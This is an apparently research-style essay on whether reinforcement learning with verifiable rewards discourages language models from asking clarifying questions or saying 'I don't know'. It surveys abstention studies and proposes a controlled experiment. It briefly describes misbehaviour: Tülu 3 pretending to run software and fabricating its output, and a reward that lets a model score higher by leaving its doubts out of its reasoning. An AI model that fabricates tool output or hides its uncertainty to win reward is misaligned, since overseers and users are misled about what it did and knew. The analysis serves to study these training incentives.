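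These results give much weaker support to any particular explanation. The same model can ask more or less often depending on its harness and instructions, so training can't be the only cause. Harnesses can't explain everything either, because all nine models in PersonaCUABench had the same tools and harness, yet their ask rates on rewritten information requests ranged from 0% to 23%. Some of that difference must come from the models, but they differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

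## How a reward for correct answers can push out questions

RLVR could make a model ask less. Suppose the prompt says only "clean up the old reports folder", but the developer's automatic check is whether the old reports are in the archive. The episode (one attempt, from the prompt to the score) ends with the model's first response. A model that archives the files scores 1 and a model that deletes them scores 0. A model that asks "Archive or delete?" also scores 0, because the episode ends before it can move the files.

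Let p be the chance that the model's best guess passes the check. Guessing has an expected score of p and asking has an expected score of 0, so guessing does better whenever p is above 0, even if p is only 0.01.

The value-of-information rule gave a different result because it used different payoffs. Under that rule, wrongly deleting the files scored −50 and asking a question subtracted only 1. This task has two separate faults. It gives a wrong deletion the same score as a question, and it ends the episode before anyone can reply, even though knowing what the user meant would raise the expected score from 0.7 to 1.

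The reward favours acting over asking, but it doesn't penalise the model for stating what it assumed. A model that says "I took this to mean archive, so I have moved the files" gets the same score as one that moves them silently.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general version of this result. If every abstention scores 0 and at least one other response scores 1, the best response is never an abstention, whatever the model believes about which answer is right. This is because, with a finite number of plausible responses, at least one must have a positive chance of being correct, and so an expected score above 0. The paper is about false statements of fact, and its definition of an error explicitly leaves out ambiguous requests, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The proof still applies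 to such requests, because it only requires the model to be unsure what the grader will accept. The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), explicitly includes requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit.

### What GRPO does with a question

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get the attempt's "advantage". A typical group has eight attempts, according to *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Physics-R1* (2026) points out that the advantages then take exactly two values when every score is 0 or 1. If a share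 m of the attempts is right, each right attempt gets √((1−m)/m) and each of the others gets −√(m/(1−m)).

Suppose the developer had deletion in mind this time. Of eight responses, two delete the files, four archive them and two ask. Only the two deletions are right, so each gets an advantage of +1.73, while each wrong guess and each question gets −0.58. Because some guesses succeed, the six guesses average (2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58) / 6, or +0.19, while the questions average −0.58. Training therefore favours whatever the guesses have in common, including going ahead without asking. It also makes the model more likely to delete files when someone says "clean up".

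The penalty for asking grows as the model's guesses improve. Once the model has learned which reading the developer prefers, it might delete the files in six of the eight responses and ask a question in the other two. Each question then gets −1.73.

The penalty for asking is even larger on clear tasks. If the prompt says "move the old reports to the archive", seven responses might move them and one might ask a question. The seven get +0.38 each and the question gets −2.65. The question was probably needless, so some penalty is reasonable. But a user would find one needless question a small nuisance, whereas the check scores it the same as a failed task.

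The direct pressure to stop asking comes from clear tasks and from tasks with missing details that a model can sometimes guess correctly. Missing details that nobody could guess, like those in HiL-Bench, would not teach a model to stop asking, because all eight responses would score 0.

GRPO also can't penalise a question the model never asks. Let q be the share of responses that ask, and let p now be the success rate of the rest. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average push against asking is q(1 − q)p. In the first example, that is 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/3, or about 0.06. For a model that asks on one clear task in a thousand and otherwise always succeeds, the push is about 0.001, and fewer than 1% of its groups of eight responses would contain a question.

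Training tasks usually specify everything the model needs to know. Training on such tasks can directly suppress clarifying questions only if the model sometimes asks them there. If it never does, any loss of questions on unclear requests must come from the model generalising from what it learned on fully specified tasks. This distinction matters for the strong form of the hypothesis.

### Four routes to fewer questions

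The direct penalty is one of four ways that rewarding correct answers could reduce clarifying questions. It should have most of its effect early in RLVR, on models that still sometimes ask questions after their earlier training, and weaken as they stop asking.

A reward for correct answers can also keep a model from getting better at asking questions. Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviours that worked only occasionally and making them robust. In a one-response episode, a question never works, so the model gets no practice at telling which gaps in a request matter, wording a question or using the reply. It might still ask as often as before, as the weak form of the hypothesis predicts.

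The common technique of choosing tasks by difficulty can make this worse. A task missing a detail that nobody could guess looks the same as one that is too hard to learn from, so a developer could unintentionally remove the tasks that need a question.

Habits learned on clear tasks can also carry over to unclear ones. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) observe that most reinforcement learning for reasoning assumes that every problem has a solution, and argue that this encourages models to fill in missing conditions. One of their test problems gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. A model trained only on solvable problems may make up a value for y. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that developers use for both testing and training, any response without the right number scores 0, so training on it favours responses that give a number. *The Missing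 "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this habit spreads to tasks where the model should decline.

This route could reduce asking even if the model never asked a question during training. But the reward alone doesn't determine how far the habit of answering without asking spreads. A model might learn to answer anything that looks like an exam problem and still ask when a user makes a vague request about a folder. Whether it does has to be measured, and *ICPO* (2026) reports that models trained with standard RLVR tend to answer underspecified requests overconfidently.

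Finally, the developer's decisions can reduce how often a model asks questions. Suppose a company trains two versions of a model that are equally good at coding, but one asks more questions. On a benchmark where nobody replies, that version will score lower, so the company may release the other one. It may also drop training examples that contain questions because models trained on them score worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Even a model trained without RLVR could therefore come to ask fewer questions.

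The direct penalty and the carried-over habit would support the strong form of the hypothesis, because in both cases RLVR itself makes the model ask less. Lack of practice supports only the weak form. Selection by benchmark score is separate from RLVR training, since a developer could change every RLVR task and still choose the model that guesses.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on this pressure on developers. They compare models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the guesser gets the higher score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, a model that says it is unsure gets the same score as one that submits a faulty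 patch.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined to answer more often, and it probably knew at least as much as o4-mini.

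A method that reduces errors can therefore seem to make a model worse. In another experiment, each of four frontier models answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced both wrong answers and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is

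p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is a slip.) An agent that is 70% sure the user wants the reports archived should archive them under the first threshold and hold back under the other two.

This fixes only one of the two faults in the folder task, because mistakes are now penalized but a question still gets no reply. If the grader treats the question as an abstention, "Archive or delete?" scores the same as "I don't know", so training doesn't teach the model to ask useful questions. The proposal also applies the same penalty to every mistake in a task, although wrongly deleting the reports is much worse than wrongly archiving them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish between errors of different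 sizes.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this diagnosis, arguing that false statements come from the nature of generative models and that Kalai and colleagues presuppose a model that can detect when it lacks a fact. The objection partly applies to clarifying questions too, since rewarding them won't help a model that doesn't detect that information is missing. But Kalai and colleagues don't attribute all errors to grading, and much of their paper explains why pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Rewards also appear to matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during RLVR significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

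*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of ability and a bad incentive as causes but don't separate the two empirically. The same problem arises with clarifying questions, since an agent that deletes the reports without asking may have learned that asking isn't rewarded, or it may never have considered that the user could want an archive.

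Stating the penalty helps only if models adjust to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints from four families of small open models and found that they responded to the prompt's wording but not to the penalty. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

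Poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037. Larger models may do better, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that all four scored worse at the 75% and 90% thresholds than a model that always abstained.

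These results mostly concern penalties stated in a prompt, rather than penalties that change the model during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* makes the related point that changing how a benchmark scores abstention changes training only where the benchmark is also used as training data. New leaderboard rules could therefore lead developers to choose different models while their RLVR tasks still reward guessing.

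Xing, in an essay on ScienceAlert about the work of Kalai and colleagues, argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs more computation to weigh its uncertainty than to guess. If so, companies might still prefer models that guess, even if every leaderboard changed its scoring. However, a user who lost three hundred files to a wrong guess would presumably have preferred a clarifying question.

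### When someone answers

The other fault in the folder task is that nobody replies. Suppose the developer adds a simulated user and scores only the final result. Let s be the chance of success after the user has answered, and c the cost of the question. Asking now beats guessing when

s − c > p.

With s = 0.95 and c = 0.1, asking has an expected reward of 0.85. The model should ask if its best guess has a 70% chance of being right, but not if the chance is 90%. Asking can be the better choice even when wrong answers carry no penalty beyond the lost point.

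Whether asking is better than guessing also depends on how often the user's reply is useful. If the user gives a useful reply with probability a, and the model otherwise falls back on its guess, asking has the higher expected reward when a(s − p) > c. With the same figures and a guess that is right 70% of the time, the reply must be useful more than 40% of the time. A simulated user that makes up its answers could therefore train a model not to ask.

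The table shows the GRPO advantages of the same eight responses to the folder task (two right guesses, four wrong guesses and two questions) under three sets of rules. In the last row, the user answers both questions, the model then completes the task correctly, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1.

| | Right guess | Wrong guess | Average guess | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
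| Only a correct first response scores | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| Wrong guesses also lose 3 points | +1.26 | −0.98 | −0.23 | +0.70 |
| A user answers | +1.10 | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.89 |

The algorithm is the same in every row. Reinforcement learning discourages questions here because wrong guesses carry no extra penalty and no user is there to reply, not because of anything inherent in the method. Changing either condition is enough to make asking earn more reward than the average guess. A developer could also reward questions directly. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), for example, gives its highest reward to responses that ask for the missing information.

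The reward that Berant and colleagues use follows the same logic as the inequality. In one worked example from their instructions to the model, a correct answer earns 100 points and each clarifying question subtracts 10. Ignoring a small penalty that encourages short answers, an additional question is then worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

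Even when asking questions raises the average reward, training may not find a good way to do it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) considers a reward equal to the value of the final medical decision minus a penalty for each request for information. The whole conversation gets a single score, so the reward doesn't distinguish helpful questions from irrelevant ones. The model may learn to ask one question and then make a decision that works for common cases. Similarly, in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models trained with GRPO kept asking questions in every run, but in one run the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes.

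A model can also keep asking questions without using the replies. When Bose and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to ask about users' preferences, rewarding only the final result, the model settled on fixed sequences of questions that ignored what the user said. Its ask rate would still look normal, even though its questions would clarify little.

### Looking things up and asking a person

Rewarding correct answers can encourage a model to find out what it doesn't know. Many training tasks let a model search the web or open files before it answers. A search doesn't end the episode, so the model can use what it finds. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes a typical reward for such tasks as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with every step of an attempt sharing the same advantage. This reinforces searches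 that lead to correct answers, even though the reward doesn't score searching itself. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) cites Search-R1 as an example, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to query a search engine.

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four look something up first, and three of them succeed. Three guess straight away, and one succeeds. The last asks the user, which ends the episode. Half of the attempts are right, so each right attempt gets +1 and every other attempt gets −1. Looking things up averages +0.5, guessing averages −0.33 and asking gets −1. The same training can therefore make a model better at looking things up but less likely to ask the user.

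An agent trained this way might open every report, check when someone last used it and read the retention policy, then delete the reports without asking whether the user wanted them archived. But some lookups rightly replace a question, so asking less often after training with tools is a problem only if the agent stops asking about things it can't find out for itself.

A reward for the final answer doesn't guarantee thorough searching either. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a search agent trained with GRPO cited fewer web pages than the SFT baseline. It tended to find an answer from the last few clues in a question without properly checking the others, because this was often enough to get the reward.

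Searching also doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer. If the agent has read everything in the folder and still doesn't know what "clean up" means, only the user can tell it. But if the episode ends after one response, the agent can score only by guessing.

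## What happens to asking and abstaining as models are trained

If the strong form of the hypothesis is true, a model will ask about fewer unclear requests after RLVR than before it. No published study appears to have made that comparison for ordinary RLVR tasks. Researchers have mostly measured abstention instead, which covers replies such as "I don't know" and, in some studies, clarifying questions. They have found that training can almost eliminate abstention and that different training tasks can bring it back.

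### Practice on solvable problems only

The sharpest drop appeared in small models trained only on solvable problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used PPO, a training algorithm related to GRPO that compares each attempt's score with a learned forecast instead of the group's average. They added an instruction to every problem telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

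They then tested the models on unanswerable questions of three kinds: maths word problems, altered competition problems, and factual questions such as where all the aliens are located. In one competition problem, someone originally wrote consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erased one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start from 1, so it has no single answer. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased.

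The models seldom refused even before training, with average rates between 0% and 20%. Training lowered the rate for every model on all three kinds of question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, nine of the twelve refusal rates (four models on three kinds of question) were 2% or less, and none was above 16%.

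The reward accounts for this. A correct answer to a solvable problem scored 1, "I don't know" scored 1 on an unanswerable problem, and everything else scored 0. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability v, and would solve it with probability p if it does have an answer. Declining has the higher expected score when

v > (1 − v) × p.

A model that solves half of the solvable problems should decline to answer when v is above one third. But if every training problem has a solution, v is always 0, and the model is never rewarded for saying "I don't know".

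The added instruction probably made the drop larger than in ordinary training. It invited the model to say "I don't know" on every problem, but that reply earned no reward. Most RLVR tasks contain no such invitation, so there are fewer of these replies for the direct penalty to suppress.

Shi and colleagues also trained each model with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. The table shows refusal rates on unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

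| | Word problems: solvable only | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual: solvable only | Factual: 10% unanswerable | Altered problems: solvable only | Altered problems: 10% unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 2% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 0% | 75% |
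| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 0% | 1% |

Three of the models ended up refusing far more often than before any training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, when its average refusal rate rose to about 90%. This is plausibly because the model almost never said "I don't know" at the start, so there were few such answers to reward. A developer who wants to reward clarifying questions could have the same problem with a model that never asks any.

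When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell modestly, by no more than five percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by up to ten points on a competition set with only 40 questions. When half were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on solvable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

The results on factual questions are the best evidence that such habits carry over to other kinds of task. All the training problems were mathematical, yet refusals on factual questions fell after training on solvable problems and rose after training on the mixture. The rise may be less impressive than it looks, because every answerable test question was about maths or science. A model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also have refused most answerable factual ones.

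### One model after each stage

These were short experimental runs on a single kind of task. Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a more realistic test because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested these checkpoints on questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give the dog at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A good reply would ask for the weight.

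The researchers count a clarifying question as an abstention, along with "I don't know", a reply that covers several readings, and an answer with enough caveats. A language model judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time. The table shows how often, on average, each checkpoint abstained when it should have.

| | Before post-training | After SFT | After preference optimisation | After RLVR |
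| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |

RLVR lowered abstention by two percentage points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues call the decline surprising and suggest that a clear-cut reward unduly influences how models handle uncertain questions. A decline at both sizes fits the strong form of the hypothesis, but one this small could also come from errors by the judge or from chance in a single training run. Both models still abstained more often after RLVR than after SFT.

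The averages hide a sharp drop in the 8B model's abstention on the questions that matter most for clarification, those missing a key detail such as the dog's weight. The drop occurred during SFT, before any reinforcement learning, and the researchers suspect that the SFT data contained few such questions. The gains elsewhere may also be inflated, because Tülu 3's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the sources of test questions.

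Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, followed unrelated habits through the same three stages of the 8B model, including giving very short replies in Malay and Indonesian and writing code without any introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function". After SFT, the habits grew stronger or weaker with no clear pattern, but they generally didn't disappear. A shift of one or two points in abstention is therefore not unusual enough to need an explanation specific to asking.

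Murray and colleagues also found that on maths problems written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, Tülu 3 often pretended to run mathematical software and made up the output. This lowered its accuracy, which RLVR on maths rewards, so that training should have removed the habit, but it didn't. The RLVR stage was therefore probably too light to show what much longer training would do to clarifying questions.

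They traced many such habits to small groups of SFT examples. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accepted true claims, the mistake became less common. A few hundred examples of asking or not asking might have a similarly large effect, and researchers could easily mistake it for an effect of RLVR.

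### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger drop in models trained to reason at length before answering. The model s1.1 abstained in 43% of the cases that called for it, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, the model its developers started from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained in 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers report an average drop of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. In relative terms, the drops were 39% and 30%.

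Neither model went through RLVR, although people often cite this result as evidence about reinforcement learning. Their developers used SFT on reasoning written by other models that had gone through RLVR. The two models may always answer because they imitate those models, or because the SFT examples mostly came from problems with definite answers. OpenAI's o1, which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained in 66% of cases, close to GPT-4o's 69%. But o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning reduces abstention either.

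The test procedure may also have discouraged the reasoning models from asking. The researchers limited the models' reasoning and then inserted the words "Final Answer" before the reply. A model is less likely to ask for the dog's weight right after a heading that calls for an answer. In a separate test, s1.1 was more accurate when it could reason for longer, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse.

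The reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found something similar in newer models. When a question lacked necessary information, the models typically mentioned the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop if it was, so the models had some help noticing the gap, but many still gave an answer.

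Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six models on maths problems with a missing number and on a sample from AbstentionBench. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two versions of a model often come from separate training runs with different data. Better answering also widens the gap between the two scores, even if the model abstains as often as before.

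They also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the replies of 83 participants. These participants recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, but did better on answerable ones. The participants spent about as long on both kinds, whereas the reasoning models tended to write more when information was missing.

To shorten the reasoning and increase abstention, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with GRPO and a reward they call SURE:

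reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain. If a model first mentions missing information in its tenth sentence, it earns 0.625 for abstaining after 40 sentences, about 0.92 for abstaining after 12, and 0.125 for guessing after 40.

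If the reasoning never mentions a gap, the last term of the formula is zero, so a wrong guess earns 0.5. A model that is going to guess anyway therefore scores higher if it leaves its doubts out of its reasoning, which would make silent guesses harder to catch.

Training with SURE nevertheless increased abstention by an average of about 15 or 17.5 percentage points (the paper gives both figures) and made the reasoning 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. A comparison run with a plainer reward matters more for the debate about RLVR. The researchers rewarded only right responses, but about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. On AbstentionBench questions, excluding those with false premises or subjective answers, the three smaller models abstained an average of 69% of the time before training, 77% after training with SURE and 85% after training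 with the plain reward. Their accuracy on answerable questions of the same kind stayed at 72% with SURE but fell to 69% with the plain reward.

A right-or-wrong reward can therefore raise or lower abstention, depending on whether the training tasks include cases in which abstaining is right. *Abstain-R1* reports a similar result from reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention and a correct explanation of what was missing. Both became more common during training, while accuracy on answerable questions held up.

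### Confidence after training

RLVR could also reduce questions by making a model more certain of its first reading of a request. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on a competition exam. Training raised the model's average confidence in its answers from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to justify the extra confidence, and the study's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

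In the folder example, deleting without asking made sense only above 98.3% confidence, so an agent would ask if it were 88% sure but delete the files if its confidence rose to 99%. The variance of the model's confidence also fell, from 0.006 to 0.001. If a model is almost equally sure of everything, its confidence is little help in choosing which requests to ask about.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on the same starting models. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident. SFT brought their confidence much closer to their actual accuracy, even on unfamiliar tasks. The starting models produced hardly any responses with moderate confidence, so GRPO had few suitably doubtful responses to reinforce.

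This evidence concerns models' confidence in their answers to clear questions. A model could be overconfident about arithmetic and still notice that "clean up" has two meanings. Nobody has shown that this kind of overconfidence leads models to ask fewer clarifying questions.

### Preference optimisation as a rival cause

Training stages other than RLVR could also discourage questions. Shaikh and colleagues tracked clarifying questions themselves through SFT and preference optimisation. They trained the open model Mistral 7B and saved ten checkpoints during each stage. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Each checkpoint then wrote the supporter's messages in conversations between people seeking and giving emotional support.

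The researchers measured how well a model's clarifying questions matched those of the human supporter, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. SFT had no detectable effect. Agreement fell as DPO training continued (correlation −0.78). Agreement on follow-up questions and on acknowledgements such as "I see" fell too.

Agreement can fall even if a model asks just as many questions, because it may ask them in different places. Clarifying questions made up 0.47% of the SFT model's messages and 0.93% of the DPO model's, compared with 3.05% of people's. Each percentage represents only a handful of messages, so the uncertainty is large, but the figures show no sign that DPO made the model ask for clarification less often. Follow-up questions, however, fell from 20% of messages to 16%.

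Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The average rate of clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements fell by 7% after training with PPO and by 12% after DPO. Agreement with people fell by about 40% with either method. Because the averages include acknowledgements, they don't show how much the rate of clarifications alone changed.

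The preference data are a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the dataset the researchers used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A model could therefore earn a better rating, on average, by asking less, but these counts include every kind of question, so they can't show that anyone rejected useful clarifying questions.

In Tülu 3, by contrast, preference optimisation raised abstention by ten percentage points at both sizes. The two studies used different preference data and measured different behaviour. A model might easily learn to add caveats, which Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention, without asking more questions. Neither preference optimisation nor RLVR therefore has a fixed effect on how a model handles unclear requests.

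Models don't always abstain less as they become more overconfident, either. Moon compared checkpoints from four open training recipes, including Tülu 3, on multiple-choice questions. From SFT to preference optimisation, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy widened by an average of 9.3 percentage points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also argues that instruction tuning and RLHF make models' confidence less reliable, even when accuracy improves. Overconfidence can therefore grow before RLVR begins, and comparing a finished reasoning model with a pretrained one doesn't show which stage caused it.

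### From abstaining to asking

A fall in abstention is only indirect evidence of a fall in clarifying questions. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal, so they would have counted a model that asked for the first number on the blackboard as failing to refuse. Kirichenko and colleagues would have counted the same question as an abstention, but they didn't report questions separately from caveats and other abstentions, so the 24-point drop they found could include a large fall in questions or none.

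Abstaining and asking also suit different situations. "I don't know" is a good reply to someone who asks where all the aliens are, and a clarifying question would be odd. If someone asks what dose to give a dog but leaves out its weight, "I don't know" is honest but much less useful than asking for the weight. Training that restores abstention could leave a model declining requests it could have completed after one short reply from the user.

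*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) provides the closest measure of how asking changes during reinforcement learning. Its agents worked on vague software requests and could question a simulated user. When the reward depended only on completing the task, the agents got worse during training at asking only when necessary. They tended to send many poor questions instead of asking about what was holding them up. Questions in this setting could help and didn't reduce the reward, and training led the agents to choose them badly rather than stop asking.

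This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which asking is worthwhile once a user can reply. It doesn't test the strong form of the claim, which concerns tasks where nobody answers. The "request ratio" in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) would suit such a test. It is the share of incomplete maths problems on which a model asks for the missing conditions. The study used it to compare models and to train them to ask, but not to compare checkpoints before and after ordinary RLVR.

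Comparisons between different models don't suggest that reasoning training eliminates questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) counted the questions models asked in situations that might call for clarification. An 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek asked 354, while the older Llama 2 13B asked 276, or 303 and 327 under prompts to reason step by step. But Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, asked the most, 383, so reasoning was not the only factor. The counts include irrelevant questions, and the models differ in age, size and training data.

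These findings also may not hold for frontier models, which are much more capable and are trained with far more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. Most of the models in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest to go through a measured RLVR stage was Tülu 3 70B. More training could strengthen the habit of guessing, or it could include enough tasks with missing information and simulated users to teach models to ask or abstain instead.

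Heavily trained models can still ask questions often. Among current products, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked most often on the rewritten requests in PersonaCUABench. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask, and other companies may do the same without saying so. A released model's ask rate therefore reflects both the effect of RLVR and anything the developer did to encourage questions, and outsiders can't separate the two from the finished model alone.

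## How to test whether benchmark training is the cause

A researcher could isolate the effect of RLVR on clarifying questions by training several copies of one checkpoint, changing only the tasks, the training method or whether anyone answers the model's questions. Studies of other behaviours have already tried most parts of this experiment.

The starting checkpoint should have gone through SFT and preference optimisation but not RLVR, and it should already ask sometimes, say on 40% of unclear tasks and 10% of clear ones. A model that never asks gives GRPO no questions to penalise, so the researcher might first have to fine-tune it on examples of good questions. Each copy then gets one of four kinds of training:

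- Clear tasks only. The prompt is "Move the old reports to the archive", and a program checks whether the files are there. A question ends the attempt and scores 0.
- Unclear tasks with no reply. This copy gets the same clear tasks plus others such as "Clean up the old reports folder". A question still ends the attempt.
- Unclear tasks with a user. The tasks are the same as for the no-reply copy, but a simulated user answers questions and the model can then finish the job.
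- SFT on clear tasks. This copy imitates correct solutions to the clear tasks until it is as accurate as the copy that learned them through RLVR.

The hidden check should require archiving in half of the unclear tasks and deletion in the other half. If it always required archiving, the model would learn that "clean up" means archive, and the request would no longer be unclear. With an even split, the best guess still succeeds half of the time, which is enough for GRPO to reinforce guessing when questions score 0.

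The reward should depend only on the final result. *When and What to Ask* (2026) used GRPO on conversations in which a judge also gave credit for covering the missing points. That may be a good way to teach asking, but in this test the copies would then differ in their reward as well as in whether they have a user. If only the result is rewarded, though, the copy with a user has no reason to drop needless questions, so it may start to ask on clear tasks too.

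### What each explanation predicts

A correctness reward could make a model ask fewer clarifying questions in four ways, three of which would produce different results on unclear tasks that the model didn't see in training.

| | Clear tasks only | Unclear tasks, no reply | Unclear tasks, with a user | SFT on clear tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training penalises questions directly | Small fall | Large fall | Rise | Little change |
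| A habit of answering carries over from clear tasks | Fall | Fall | Smaller fall or a rise | Fall, if imitation also builds the habit |
| The model gets no practice at asking | No change | No change | Rise | No change |

If the strong form of the hypothesis is right, the copy trained by RLVR on clear tasks will ask fewer clarifying questions than the starting checkpoint. If the SFT copy shows the same drop, the cause is training on clear tasks, not reinforcement learning, and developers would have to look at their SFT data too. If neither copy asks fewer questions, and only the copy trained with a user asks more, the weak form is right.

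If the clear-task copy asks fewer questions after training, there are two possible causes. GRPO could have reduced the questions directly, because the starting checkpoint asks on 10% of clear tasks and GRPO penalises those questions, or the change could have carried over from the answers the model practised. An extra run could separate the two by removing every attempt that contains a question before GRPO calculates the group's average. Any fall that remains must have carried over from the practised answers.

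Testing the fourth route, selection by benchmark score, needs no further training. The researcher can pick the saved checkpoints with the best benchmark scores across all the runs and see whether they ask fewer clarifying questions than the average checkpoint.

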